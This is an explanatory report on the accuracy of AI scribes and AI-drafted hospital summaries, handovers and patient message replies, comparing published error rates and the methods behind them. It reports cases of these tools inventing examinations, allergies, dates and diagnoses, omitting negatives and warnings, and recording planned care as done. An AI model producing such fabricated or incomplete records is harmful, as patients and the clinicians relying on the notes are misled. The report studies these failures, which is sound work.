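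A doctor would usually notice the wrong sex in a note about a patient she had just seen, and a later reader might wonder whether the note was in the wrong file. A wrong date of birth is easier to overlook, and the scribe that Menz and colleagues tested got nine wrong. Staff often use the date of birth to check that they have the right person's record.

Invented dates have a slightly different cause. One patient said that the pain had started yesterday, and the note gave its onset as "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The scribe had apparently counted back from the day the team ran the test, but the patient had not mentioned mid-morning. Counting back would often give the correct date in a real clinic, so this error is weaker evidence against the products than an invented name. Scribes also added a definite year to vague dates, which accounted for 21 findings from two consultations. "Last December"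 became December 2025, which did not fit the patient's stated age.

The reviewing models rated only two of the 44 findings about invented dates as highly important. Some could still matter, because doctors choose certain treatments based on how long a symptom has lasted. A precise date also suggests that somebody asked the patient for one.

### Missing diagnoses and examinations that never happened

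In one consultation, a doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note recorded the resulting advice but left this out, so the next doctor would have to infer the diagnosis from the advice. All 53 findings of this kind came from the product that worked from transcripts. The team thinks the product's note format is to blame, in which case the supplier could probably fix the problem.

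Scribes can also add diagnoses. Draper and colleagues found that four of the seven products they studied suggested a diagnosis the clinician had not proposed, each time in a consultation about prostate symptoms. A medical officer in the outpatient trial complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes a patient's account of a misdiagnosis in their summary. The patient noticed it only because they worked in healthcare, and when they raised it they were told it was a typo.

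The invented examinations are perhaps the most surprising errors in the census. On one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The template probably had a heading for examination findings, and the model filled it with the patient's account.

Doctors give more weight to what a colleague observed than to what a patient described over the phone. A later reader might decide not to examine the rash because the note suggests a colleague already had. Thirteen related findings concern measurements. One patient reported a temperature of 37°C, taken at home, and the note listed it among the clinician's observations as 13.7°C. Anyone would spot that number as an error, but if the scribe had copied it correctly, readers couldn't have told from the note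 that the clinician hadn't measured it.

Fox and colleagues can't say how common invented examinations are, because they had no reliable list of which consultations took place remotely. *Beyond human ears* (2025), a review of the risks of AI scribes, also lists examinations that never occurred among the known failures. Almost all the family doctors interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) said their scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly, and they had to type that section themselves. This complaint may partly concern missing findings rather than invented ones, since the tool has nothing to record when a doctor examines a knee in silence. The doctors also found the summaries of phone calls poorer.

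### Plans, retractions, denials and warnings

The census includes errors much like Mrs Ellis's false grab rail referral. In one consultation, a patient was supposed to arrange an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but the note recorded it as already done in the clinic. In another, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. Fox and colleagues found 46 errors of these two kinds and graded 44 of them critical.

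One possible reason is that clinical notes mostly describe things that have already happened. A model that has learned this style may turn "we'll get you an ECG" into a completed test when it shortens the sentence. These errors are probably more common than the count suggests. The reviewing models rejected more than 95% of the candidates in the category, because a firm statement in the note could often be a reasonable reading of what the doctor had said.

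The retraction case involved a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The clinician proposed one, then immediately corrected themselves: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. One of them was working from a written transcript that included the correction, so its error did not come from mishearing. Some of the notes also contradicted their own treatment plans, which a careful reader might notice. People often correct themselves when they talk, so suppliers ought to test for this error even though the census has only one example.

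False denials reverse what a patient said or a clinician found. A patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that there was neither. Doctors' notes often list symptoms the patient does not have, because an absent symptom can help rule out an illness. A model that imitates these lists may add a false denial that sounds routine.

Leaving out a negative can cause similar harm. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case that Healthwatch England collected from the health service. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of damage to the protective coating around the nerves. The AI scribe left out "null", so the patient's notes showed a finding associated with multiple sclerosis.

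Warnings lost their urgency in a similar way. A clinician told a patient to get in touch urgently if they gained weight suddenly, but the note gave this as a reason to book a routine appointment. Sudden weight gain can mean that fluid is building up, as it does when heart failure gets worse. If the patient rings the surgery, a receptionist or nurse who checks the note may offer an appointment next week. The junior doctors in the simulation also worried about vague follow-up instructions.

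Some smaller groups of errors in the census would be very hard to spot without the conversation. One note gave a patient's recalled HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as 7.0% instead of about 7.7%. Since 7% is a common treatment target, the error could make poorly controlled diabetes look well controlled. Another note said the patient's mother, rather than her grandmother, had breast cancer, which could affect how doctors assess the patient's own risk. A third left out advice to stay off work, although the patient was a nurse.

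### How much of this happens in working clinics

Evidence from live use confirms that many of these errors reach real notes, but how often is much less clear. Healthwatch England received 44 accounts through a survey that people chose to answer. Several described errors that staff had missed, while one person said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Accounts like these can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people are unlikely to write in about an ordinary, accurate note.

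Clinicians who have checked their own notes report more reassuring results. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes an audit of random notes in which clinicians found fabrications and omissions infrequent and considered the tool safe as long as somebody examined every note. In a larger pilot reported by Medical Economics (2026), doctors found omissions in 18% of 356 notes and fabrications in 11.5%, but judged 94.7% of the notes free of significant errors.

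That differs greatly from the census, in which about a third of notes contained an error and most of the errors were graded critical. The census team did not have patient records, which probably explains part of the difference. The doctors in the pilots could also report only the errors they noticed, while the census team searched each note twelve times with the transcript to hand. The two approaches found surprisingly similar rates of omissions, and 15.4% of notes in the census contained at least one. The true rate of serious errors in ordinary clinics probably lies between the pilots' figures and the census's, and would vary with the kind of work. Fox and colleagues cite an NHS trust's evaluation of four products in hospital services, which found that accuracy depended more on the clinical setting than on the product.

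Draper and colleagues similarly found that scribes made a median of five errors in a consultation about a rash and none in one about headaches. The doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan for the headaches, but the rash was still unexplained and needed more tests. If uncertainty makes scribes less accurate, they will do worst in conversations, including many social care assessments, where the next professional most needs a careful account of what is still unknown.

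### What a linked patient record would prevent

A scribe connected to the record system can often see the patient's name, sex and date of birth, and the date of the appointment. Fox and colleagues estimated how much difference this might make by recounting without the errors that such access might prevent. Excluding invented names and sexes lowered the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding invented calendar dates as well lowered it to 24.8%. Of the 177 notes with errors, 37 had only errors of these kinds.

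They warn against treating 24.8% as the error rate of a connected scribe. Access to the patient's record might not prevent every invented date, but it might prevent other kinds of error. Software could compare a drafted medication list with the existing one and flag nifedipine as an addition. It could check a half-remembered blood sugar result against the laboratory's figure. If the booking system showed that an appointment was by telephone, the software could remove the physical examination heading from the template. The census did not test any of these measures, but they seem practical.

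A patient's record would help less with a new prescription, because Cetraben would not be on the existing medication list. It would not help with facts that exist only in the conversation, such as the doctor's diagnosis, the splint she decided against or the warning about weight gain. Errors in those facts account for much of what remains once the invented identities and dates are removed.

AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's errors into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports that, in simulated encounters, two products copied 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors. When the interpreter had misreported the patient, they repeated eight and ten of the ten errors. They repeated far fewer when the interpreter had misreported the clinician, perhaps because they could draw on the clinician's own words in English. A patient who depends on an interpreter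 may also be unable to read the note and spot the mistake.

In the aspirin case, connecting the scribe to a record that showed no drug allergies might have led it to flag the invented allergy. But records go out of date, which is partly why doctors ask about allergies. If a patient reports a bad reaction last month and the record still lists "no known allergies", the scribe must either choose one or show the doctor the conflict. Fox and colleagues did not give their scribes a record, so the census can't show which they would do.

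## Errors in summaries, letters, messages and care plans

When a tool drafts from existing records, one note in a file may contradict another. Hospitals use language models to summarise patients' records, write handover notes between shifts and draft discharge summaries, which tell the family doctor what happened in hospital. The drafts are often less complete than doctors' own versions, and studies disagree widely about how much of the content is made up. There are hardly any measurements for social care paperwork.

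### Why a file is harder to summarise than a visit

A hospital file can contain hundreds of notes by dozens of people, and much of it is repetition. Staff often copy yesterday's note into today's without updating it, so a diagnosis that a test ruled out on Tuesday may still appear in Friday's note. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) lists unedited copying among the habits that make notes worse.

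Tools are also limited in how much they can read. One that the University of California, San Diego tested in 2024 could handle about 6,000 words at a time, including its own answer. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) quotes a doctor whose summary covered only two notes for this reason. Newer models accept far more text, but processing it costs more. At Duke University's hospitals, a typical request to a tool called Scout cost $1.51 when it searched the whole record and 13 cents when it searched the last 30 days, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Duke has since replaced the whole-record option with a two-year window, so a search would miss a bad drug reaction from three years ago unless a more recent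 entry mentioned it.

Some tools get around the limit by summarising in stages. Small and colleagues tested one at New York University (NYU) that summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, listed what had changed from day to day, and wrote the final account from those lists. The final account often had events in the wrong order. Newer models can read enough at once not to need this workaround.

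The reviewer is also less able to check the draft from memory. The social worker who visited Mrs Ellis can compare a draft with what she remembers of the visit, but a doctor who signs a discharge summary may have first met the patient that morning. To check the summary, the doctor would have to reread the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

### What the 12% figure counts

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues. They collected 706 summaries from seven hospitals to study IP Insights, which summarises patients' records inside Epic, a widely used hospital record system.

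The 12% is a share of individual statements, not of summaries. The team split the summaries into short statements, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in 671 of the summaries as hallucinations. The average summary had about 60 statements, about seven of them flagged. The share of summaries with at least one flagged statement is probably much higher than 12%.

The main weakness is the detector, which the team checked against doctors' judgements on only five summaries. It disagreed with the doctors on about nine of 295 statements. If it disagreed equally often elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, and five summaries are too few to be confident even of that range. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated but doesn't break them down by type or seriousness, so some may be altered facts or trivial slips.

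The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. This might be reasonable where notes repeat each other, but the summary will miss any fact that appears only in the unused notes. When staff regenerated a summary, the second version had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, which seems too many when a typical summary contains several doubtful statements.

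Duke's results are much better. Scout links each claim it makes to its source. In an earlier randomised trial, which Yeh and colleagues summarise, it cut the time staff needed for a task by 37.6%, and a manual review of 187 claims found no fabrications. If those claims were typical, the true rate is probably below 2%. Duke developed Scout itself, and people rather than software judged the claims, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a rate of 12% is avoidable for this kind of tool.

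In a study by Kahl and colleagues, ten doctors tried the San Diego tool on recent patients' records and commented on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and false information five times. One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered mentioned them. Another described a narrowed heart valve as moderately narrowed when the specialist had written "severe". The doctors could only comment on omissions they noticed, so 46 may be an undercount.

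### Discharge summaries by AI and by doctors

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI drafts with doctors' summaries for 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. The 22 reviewers, who didn't know which were which, liked both equally. But the AI drafts contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the doctors' summaries, and omissions accounted for most of the difference. Reviewers thought that only six errors in the AI drafts and five in the doctors' summaries could cause permanent harm.

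In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, each with an unedited AI draft and a doctor's version. Readers rated the AI drafts as equally correct but less complete. Both readers trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%. Twenty of the AI drafts scored very badly for completeness, and nine of those lacked the plan for further care. The readers reported no fabrications, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they could not see the full record and so could not have told a plausible invented test result from a real one.

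At NYU, Small and colleagues gave junior doctors ten minutes to read a patient's record, then three minutes each to improve an AI-written version and a doctor-written version. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found the AI ones more complete. But they thought the doctor's version had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, and the AI version in only 19. Most of the differences were slight. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors.

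Length may explain much of the apparent contradiction in the results on completeness. The Dutch drafts averaged 124 words, against 204 for the doctors', while the NYU drafts were longer than the doctors' before editing, at 282 words against 226. If length does explain the difference, hospitals could reduce omissions by asking for longer drafts, though these would take more time to check and may contain more mistakes.

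The American studies covered fairly short stays, of three to six days in San Francisco and four to eight at NYU, partly because the models couldn't process longer records. Someone who spends six weeks in hospital and then needs a care package has a much longer file, and error rates may be higher for such patients.

Some mistakes can be prevented without a better language model. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* found that 25 German drafts had an average of 2.84 mistakes each, and that a third gave the wrong age for the patient. The model had miscalculated it from the date of birth. Ordinary software can calculate the age and give it to the model.

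A tool in live use at Stanford emailed overnight drafts of discharge summaries to 11 hospital doctors for ten weeks, and they could use, edit or ignore them, according to epocrates. According to *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* in Healthcare Purchasing News, the doctors reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the summaries as low risk. These results are encouraging, but they are based on the doctors' own reports.

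### How a possibility becomes a diagnosis

Summaries can get the reasons for a decision wrong as well as the facts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated family practice records, one AI summary said a patient's diabetes medication was being increased "due to worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test that could have shown worsening control hadn't been done yet.

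Suppose Mrs Ellis spent two nights in hospital after her fall. The table follows one remark from the ward to her care plan.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Ward doctor's note | "Muddled overnight, probably urine infection. Dementia possible. Repeat memory test in six weeks when infection has cleared." |
| AI-drafted discharge summary | "Urine infection, treated. Confusion, possible dementia." |
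| AI-drafted digest of her file for the social worker | "History of falls, urine infection and dementia." |
| AI-drafted care plan | "Because of her dementia, Mrs Ellis needs her daughter to manage her money." |

The discharge summary is still defensible, but it omits the likely explanation and the repeat test, so her family doctor has no reason to arrange the test that might have shown there was nothing wrong with her memory. The digest then omits the word "possible". In the care plan, a muddled night has become a reason to take away her control of her money, and staff may start asking her daughter questions instead of her.

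A social worker who checks the care plan against the digest will find dementia in both. If she goes back to the discharge summary, she may notice the missing "possible", but only the ward note shows what the doctor thought. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add links from each fact in a draft to the clinical notes. Such links would help if they led to the ward note rather than another summary, and if the social worker opened them and read the whole entry.

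### Replies to patients' messages

Many patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use a model to draft the replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports on an analysis of 146,000 such conversations and warns that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves.

The paper behind the announcement does not measure that. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations and tested the models' drafts on three sets of messages (300, 100 and 300). Many of the test messages were real, but no clinician edited a draft in live use, because the hospital network does not allow the models to draft replies to live messages. Another model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much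 the clinician would have to add or delete.

By that measure, the best drafts would save clinicians about a quarter of the editing. When the team used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the saving was similar, at 24%, because clinicians answer the same message differently. A low score therefore doesn't mean that most of a draft is wrong, but drafts may save less effort than their fluency would lead one to expect.

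More worryingly, the paper found that models tend to answer when a clinician would ask a question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special prompts or training did so in only 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. In one case that Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

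That draft would end the conversation before the patient has given the important information. An audit that looked only for false statements might pass it, and a busy doctor could easily send it (a separate simulation has tested how often doctors notice bad drafts). Training can help. After Seegmiller and colleagues trained the models on the kinds of content clinicians value, including questions, 29% of drafts asked about symptoms.

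### Nursing handovers and treatment plans

Three hospitals in Taiwan use a model to draft the notes that nurses pass to the next shift. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, including the nurse's checks. Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month.

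That is not an error rate, because a nurse may add something that happened at the bedside five minutes earlier or only change the wording, and a draft that nobody changed may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues plan to compare the drafts with the finished notes, which would be a much better test of accuracy. They also changed the form. The old one had a blank space for the nurse's recommendations, which the model now fills with suggested priorities and things to watch for. A nurse in a hurry may accept a sensible generic list and forget to add that the patient gets frightened at night and tries to climb out of bed.

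In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated AI handover notes below doctors' notes for correctness (4.52 against 4.90 out of five) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50). Epic's End of Shift tool is already in live use, according to McGunigal (2025) in *Healthcare Intelligence*, but there seems to be no public count of its errors.

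Results for one type of document may not carry over to another, even with the same software. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* describes a Korean system that drafts emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthetic assessments. Reviewers gave the summaries 4.73 for safety and the assessments 3.88. They expected an assessment to have a bad effect on decisions in 16.5% of their ratings and a good effect in 34.5%. Assessments may be harder because the model has to decide which parts of a patient's history matter for the operation.

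Plans are harder still, because the right answer may not be in the file. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* (Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues, 2025) reports what seems to be the only direct test, in which a model suggested how to finish 20 eye clinic notes and six of its plans were unsafe. For one patient, the doctor restarted two kinds of eye drops and asked for a review in four weeks, while the model wrote "Continue. Monitor response." For another, the doctor planned an operation to remove a tube, and the model suggested coming back in six months. Twenty cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but vague plans like the first are a particular worry in social care, because "continue to monitor" looks like a plan but doesn't tell a care worker what to do.

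### Paperwork that nobody has measured

There seem to be no published error rates for AI-drafted social care plans, referral letters, funding applications or care home daily notes. Research on summaries of long-term care records has looked mainly at gender bias. The lack of error rates for referral letters is surprising, since GPs already use AI scribes to write them. If a letter leaves out weight loss, the hospital doctor who sorts referrals could put a patient with possible cancer in the wrong queue, because the doctor usually has little other information.

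The closest evidence on eligibility paperwork comes from mental health research. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, a model read interview transcripts, scored people's symptoms and wrote reports. Experts judged 93.3% of the reports they checked to be fully accurate, but 2.7% contained invented statements that affected the score. Mostly, the model had used wording from the scoring guidance to write that a symptom was distressing or interfered with daily life, when the person had never said so.

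Funding forms could lead to the same mistake, because they also list the criteria a person has to meet. A model given these criteria may describe Mrs Ellis in their wording whether or not it fits her. A model could also understate a person's needs. Assessors for NHS continuing healthcare, which pays for care outside hospital in England, grade needs with words such as "moderate", "high" and "severe". Somebody could lose their funding because of a slip like the one in the San Diego heart valve summary.

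Care home staff write short daily notes, often at the end of a tiring shift. A pattern across entries, such as a resident leaving her lunch three times in a week, matters more than any single entry. If a model condenses a month of entries into "eating well, occasional poor appetite", staff might not weigh her until her clothes are loose.

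## Why error rates disagree, and how AI notes compare with staff notes

Published rates of fabrication in AI summaries of medical text range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of these summaries. Some of that range reflects real differences between tools and documents. But researchers also count in different units and judge by different standards, and either choice can change the rate for the same notes from 1% to 30%.

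### Sentences, notes and errors

Suppose a social worker signs off ten AI-drafted notes in a week, each 30 sentences long. Three of the notes contain one invented sentence each, and the ten notes together leave out nine facts. Inventions then account for 1% of sentences (3 of 300) and 25% of errors (3 of 12), and they appear in 30% of notes (3 of 10). A supplier could correctly quote the 1% and a critic the 30%.

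*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported the 1.47% as a share of sentences. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly varying the instructions. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the transcript did not support.

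The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a small risk per sentence adds up. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, about 64% of such notes (0.9853³⁰) would contain no fabrications and about 36% would contain at least one.

Some notes contain several fabrications, which lowers that figure. In one experiment, the model first split the transcript into a list of separate facts, and this version produced 54 of the 191 fabrications, all in 25 notes. The other 137 could be in at most 137 more notes, so at most 162 of the 450 notes (again 36%) contained a fabrication. If the affected notes had two fabrications each on average, the share would be about 21%.

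The omission rate in the same study is even easier to misread. The doctors marked 1,712 omissions, nine for every fabrication, yet the omission rate Asgari and colleagues report, 3.45%, is only a little over twice the fabrication rate. This is because the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while the fabrication rate is a share of the far fewer sentences in the notes.

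The census by Fox and colleagues drew partly on the same collection of mock consultations as the GPT-4 study, and found an error in 43.4% of the notes written from it, about 30 times the GPT-4 study's headline figure of 1.47%. But the GPT-4 study recorded far more errors per note. Its doctors marked about 4.2 errors a note, counting omissions, while the census found roughly half an error a note across all its material, after allowing for duplicates. Most of the errors in the GPT-4 study were minor omissions of a kind that the census would probably have excluded.

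### Which mistakes count

If a patient mentions her blue inhaler and the note lists asthma, some reviewers would call that a fabrication and others a sensible inference. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of AI-written documents in inpatient rehabilitation, counted these separately. Its reviewers classed 9.0% of 1,190 phrases as hallucinations and another 19.7% as deductions. A stricter team could have counted both as hallucinations and reported 28.7%.

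Research by a documentation supplier shows the same effect. Vachhani and colleagues (2026), whose results Fox and colleagues cite, checked one set of notes under two definitions of unsupported content. The rate of flagged content was 35.2% when they counted reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported, and 9.1% when they accepted them. The right definition for a service probably depends on who reads the note next. A GP may be happy for the software to infer asthma from an inhaler, but a social worker assessing somebody's capacity to manage money should not have to guess which statements the person made.

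Severity thresholds change the figures too. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could alter the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that test, 84 of the 191 fabrications were major, or about 0.65% of all sentences. So were 286 of the 1,712 omissions. Omissions were much less likely to be major, but they were so common that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one.

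Two audits can also report similar averages but count different kinds of error. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports an average of 2.9 errors a note for two commercial AI scribes, counting every error the reviewing doctors found. According to Federal Practitioner, a 2025 audit of five scribes led by Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, found an average of 3.0 errors a case, counting only errors that could cause moderate to severe harm. If the two audits were otherwise alike, the scribes in Anderson's did considerably worse.

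Suppliers can publish scores that leave out minor errors without making this obvious. Fox and colleagues point to a supplier that reported a score of 90.2% for capturing information but counted something as missing only if the gap was major or critical. A buyer might reasonably assume that the tool had recorded 90.2% of all the information.

Severity grades are unreliable without written rules. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two leading AI models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance. A written rubric improved agreement considerably. Two clinicians who used that rubric on findings from the census gave the same grade as the models in 25 of 32 cases. Where they differed, one always chose the more serious grade and the other the less serious one.

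### The same errors under two instructions

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their strictness had affected the census. They had Claude judge again the 1,295 possible errors that their software had proposed in 115 of the 565 notes. They changed only the instruction, keeping the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same.

Under the original instruction, Claude had to reject any error it could reasonably explain away, including paraphrases, normal documentation habits, justified inferences and anything clinically unimportant. When in doubt, it had to reject the error. Under the lenient instruction, Claude had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

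Claude upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. It changed its verdict on 902 candidates, always from rejected to upheld. The table also shows results for the OpenAI model that served as second reviewer and for the full panel.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error | Errors upheld per note |
|---|---|---|---|
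| Claude, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| OpenAI model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 |

The choice of reviewing model also made a large difference. If the team had used only the OpenAI model, with the same strict instruction, it would have found errors in more than half of these notes. The figure of one note in three therefore depends on this particular panel as well as on the scribes, and another careful team could have published a much higher figure.

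The instruction affected verdicts on some kinds of error far more than others. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Misplaced text is easy to defend because the statement is true and appears in the note. But a home care worker who looked for Mrs Ellis's latex allergy under "Risks for care staff" and didn't find it would want it moved there.

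Neither instruction gives the true error rate. The strict count is closer to the number of mistakes anyone would find hard to excuse, so it is useful for judging danger. The lenient count is a better guide to workload, because it is closer to how much a conscientious reader would want to correct. Nearly nine corrections a note would probably take longer than the minute or so that an AI draft seems to save.

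Error rates also depend on the type of consultation. In the census, only 13.5% of notes from one small set of scripted conversations contained errors, a far lower rate than for the recordings of UK clinicians. A service that tested a scribe only on tidy scripts would probably underestimate how often it makes errors.

### What the human checks add

Clinicians seem to judge notes more like the lenient reviewer. In the blind checks of the census, the two clinicians accepted all 13 errors that the panel had rejected and nearly all of those it had upheld.

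That supports the published findings, but it is a weak test of whether clinicians would dismiss a false alarm. The team had planted no baseless errors among the items the clinicians saw. The 13 rejected items came from a pool of 1,697 that the panel had first rated highly important and then rejected, so they were among the most likely to be genuine. One of the two clinicians was also an author who had designed the checking method, which is why the team brought in the other from outside the study.

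Another of the paper's checks suggests the opposite. The physician author looked at ten omissions that the panel had rejected and thought none of them needed reporting, though two were impossible to judge from the material provided. Eight of the ten came with only part of the note, from which a doctor can judge whether a fact needed recording but not whether it appears elsewhere in the note.

More clinicians would not necessarily settle the matter. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement scored 0.24, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The results of one doctor's audit may partly reflect that doctor's judgement, so services that want to compare their results over time need written rules and at least some double-checking.

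### Why omissions range from 23% to 86% of errors

The census found a much smaller share of omissions than other audits, and the methods of three of those audits help to explain why.

Biro and his colleagues at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Junior doctors read the doctor's part aloud for an AI scribe, then checked its draft for errors. Each script had two readings per product, which gave 44 drafts, and 31 contained errors. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest. The table's details of the Anderson and Kernberg audits come from Fox and colleagues.

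| Audit | What it covered | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro, product A | 22 drafts | Junior doctors checked drafts of scripts they had just read aloud | 83% |
| Biro, product B | 22 drafts | The same method | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues (2025) | 14 simulated visits, five scribes | Graders compared notes with a rubric for each case | 76.3% |
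| Kernberg and colleagues (2024) | ChatGPT-4 notes from transcripts | Two experts scored notes against a list of key facts | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, three scribes | Models searched for particular mistakes, and others tried to refute them | 23.1% |

A reviewer who checks a note against a list of facts it should contain will find omissions easily, because every unticked item is one. The list is much less useful for finding fabrications, which by definition are not on it. This probably raised the proportion of errors that were omissions in the Kernberg audit, which counted an average of 23.6 errors per case, and perhaps in Anderson's.

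The census had the opposite bias, because its strict panel rejected possible omissions much more often than possible fabrications. If the panel had rejected both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest group. A model reviewed a sample of 40 rejected omissions and attributed ten of the rejections to the panel's rule that a fact was not missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. Other researchers count a fact as missing if it is absent from the section where it belongs.

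Strictness cannot explain the whole gap. Even under the lenient instruction, omissions were only 28.2% of the errors that Claude upheld. They made up only 31.1% of the candidates, so no reviewer who accepted most of the list could have reached 80%. The software also searched each note for ten other specific kinds of mistake, and finding more of those makes omissions a smaller share of the total.

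Proving that something is missing is also slow. The outside clinician in the census took a median of two minutes to judge a finding, but spent almost 14 minutes on one missing diagnosis because it meant reading the whole transcript. A reviewer in a hurry will tend to confirm wrong doses and skip missing information.

Some of the variation between audits reflects real differences between products. The same people reviewed both of Biro's products by the same method, yet omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Much of the difference was irrelevant or misplaced text, which was 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's. A hospital that switched between them might need to warn its staff about different mistakes.

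For someone deciding what to check, the number of omissions matters more than their share of all errors, because the share can fall simply because fabrications have increased. If a note leaves out that a person has stopped taking her tablets, she is no safer when the note also falsely records that she slept well.

### How AI notes compare with notes by staff

None of the rates so far establishes whether AI makes records worse. Stephen Morgan points out that the alternative to an AI draft is a busy worker's own note, but the census included no notes written by clinicians, so it can't be used to compare the two. In a fair test, the same people would review both kinds of note from the same visits by the same standard.

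The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, came close to that. Its researchers recorded the audio of five simulated primary care visits and gave the recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including doctors, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written each one. Each visit had 11 AI notes and three human ones, and six raters scored every note, according to NEJM Clinician.

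The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The largest gap was in a case of acute back pain recorded with background noise, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The AI notes also scored lower on each of the ten qualities the raters assessed, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination, with especially large gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

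The rating scale is a weak point. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two sets of ratings of 220 emergency department notes, using a version of the same scale, had a correlation of 0.07, so one rating barely predicted the other. But having six raters per note should average out some of that noise, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap in the same direction in every case. The raters may have recognised the style of AI notes, which could have affected their scores even though nobody had told them which notes were which.

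The study's conditions favoured the human note-takers, because they were not writing up a visit at the end of a full clinic and no clinician corrected the AI tools' drafts. But the study left out professional human scribes, who might have written even better notes. According to Federal Practitioner, the Veterans Health Administration sponsored the work as part of a technology competition, and contracts prevented the researchers from drawing conclusions about individual products.

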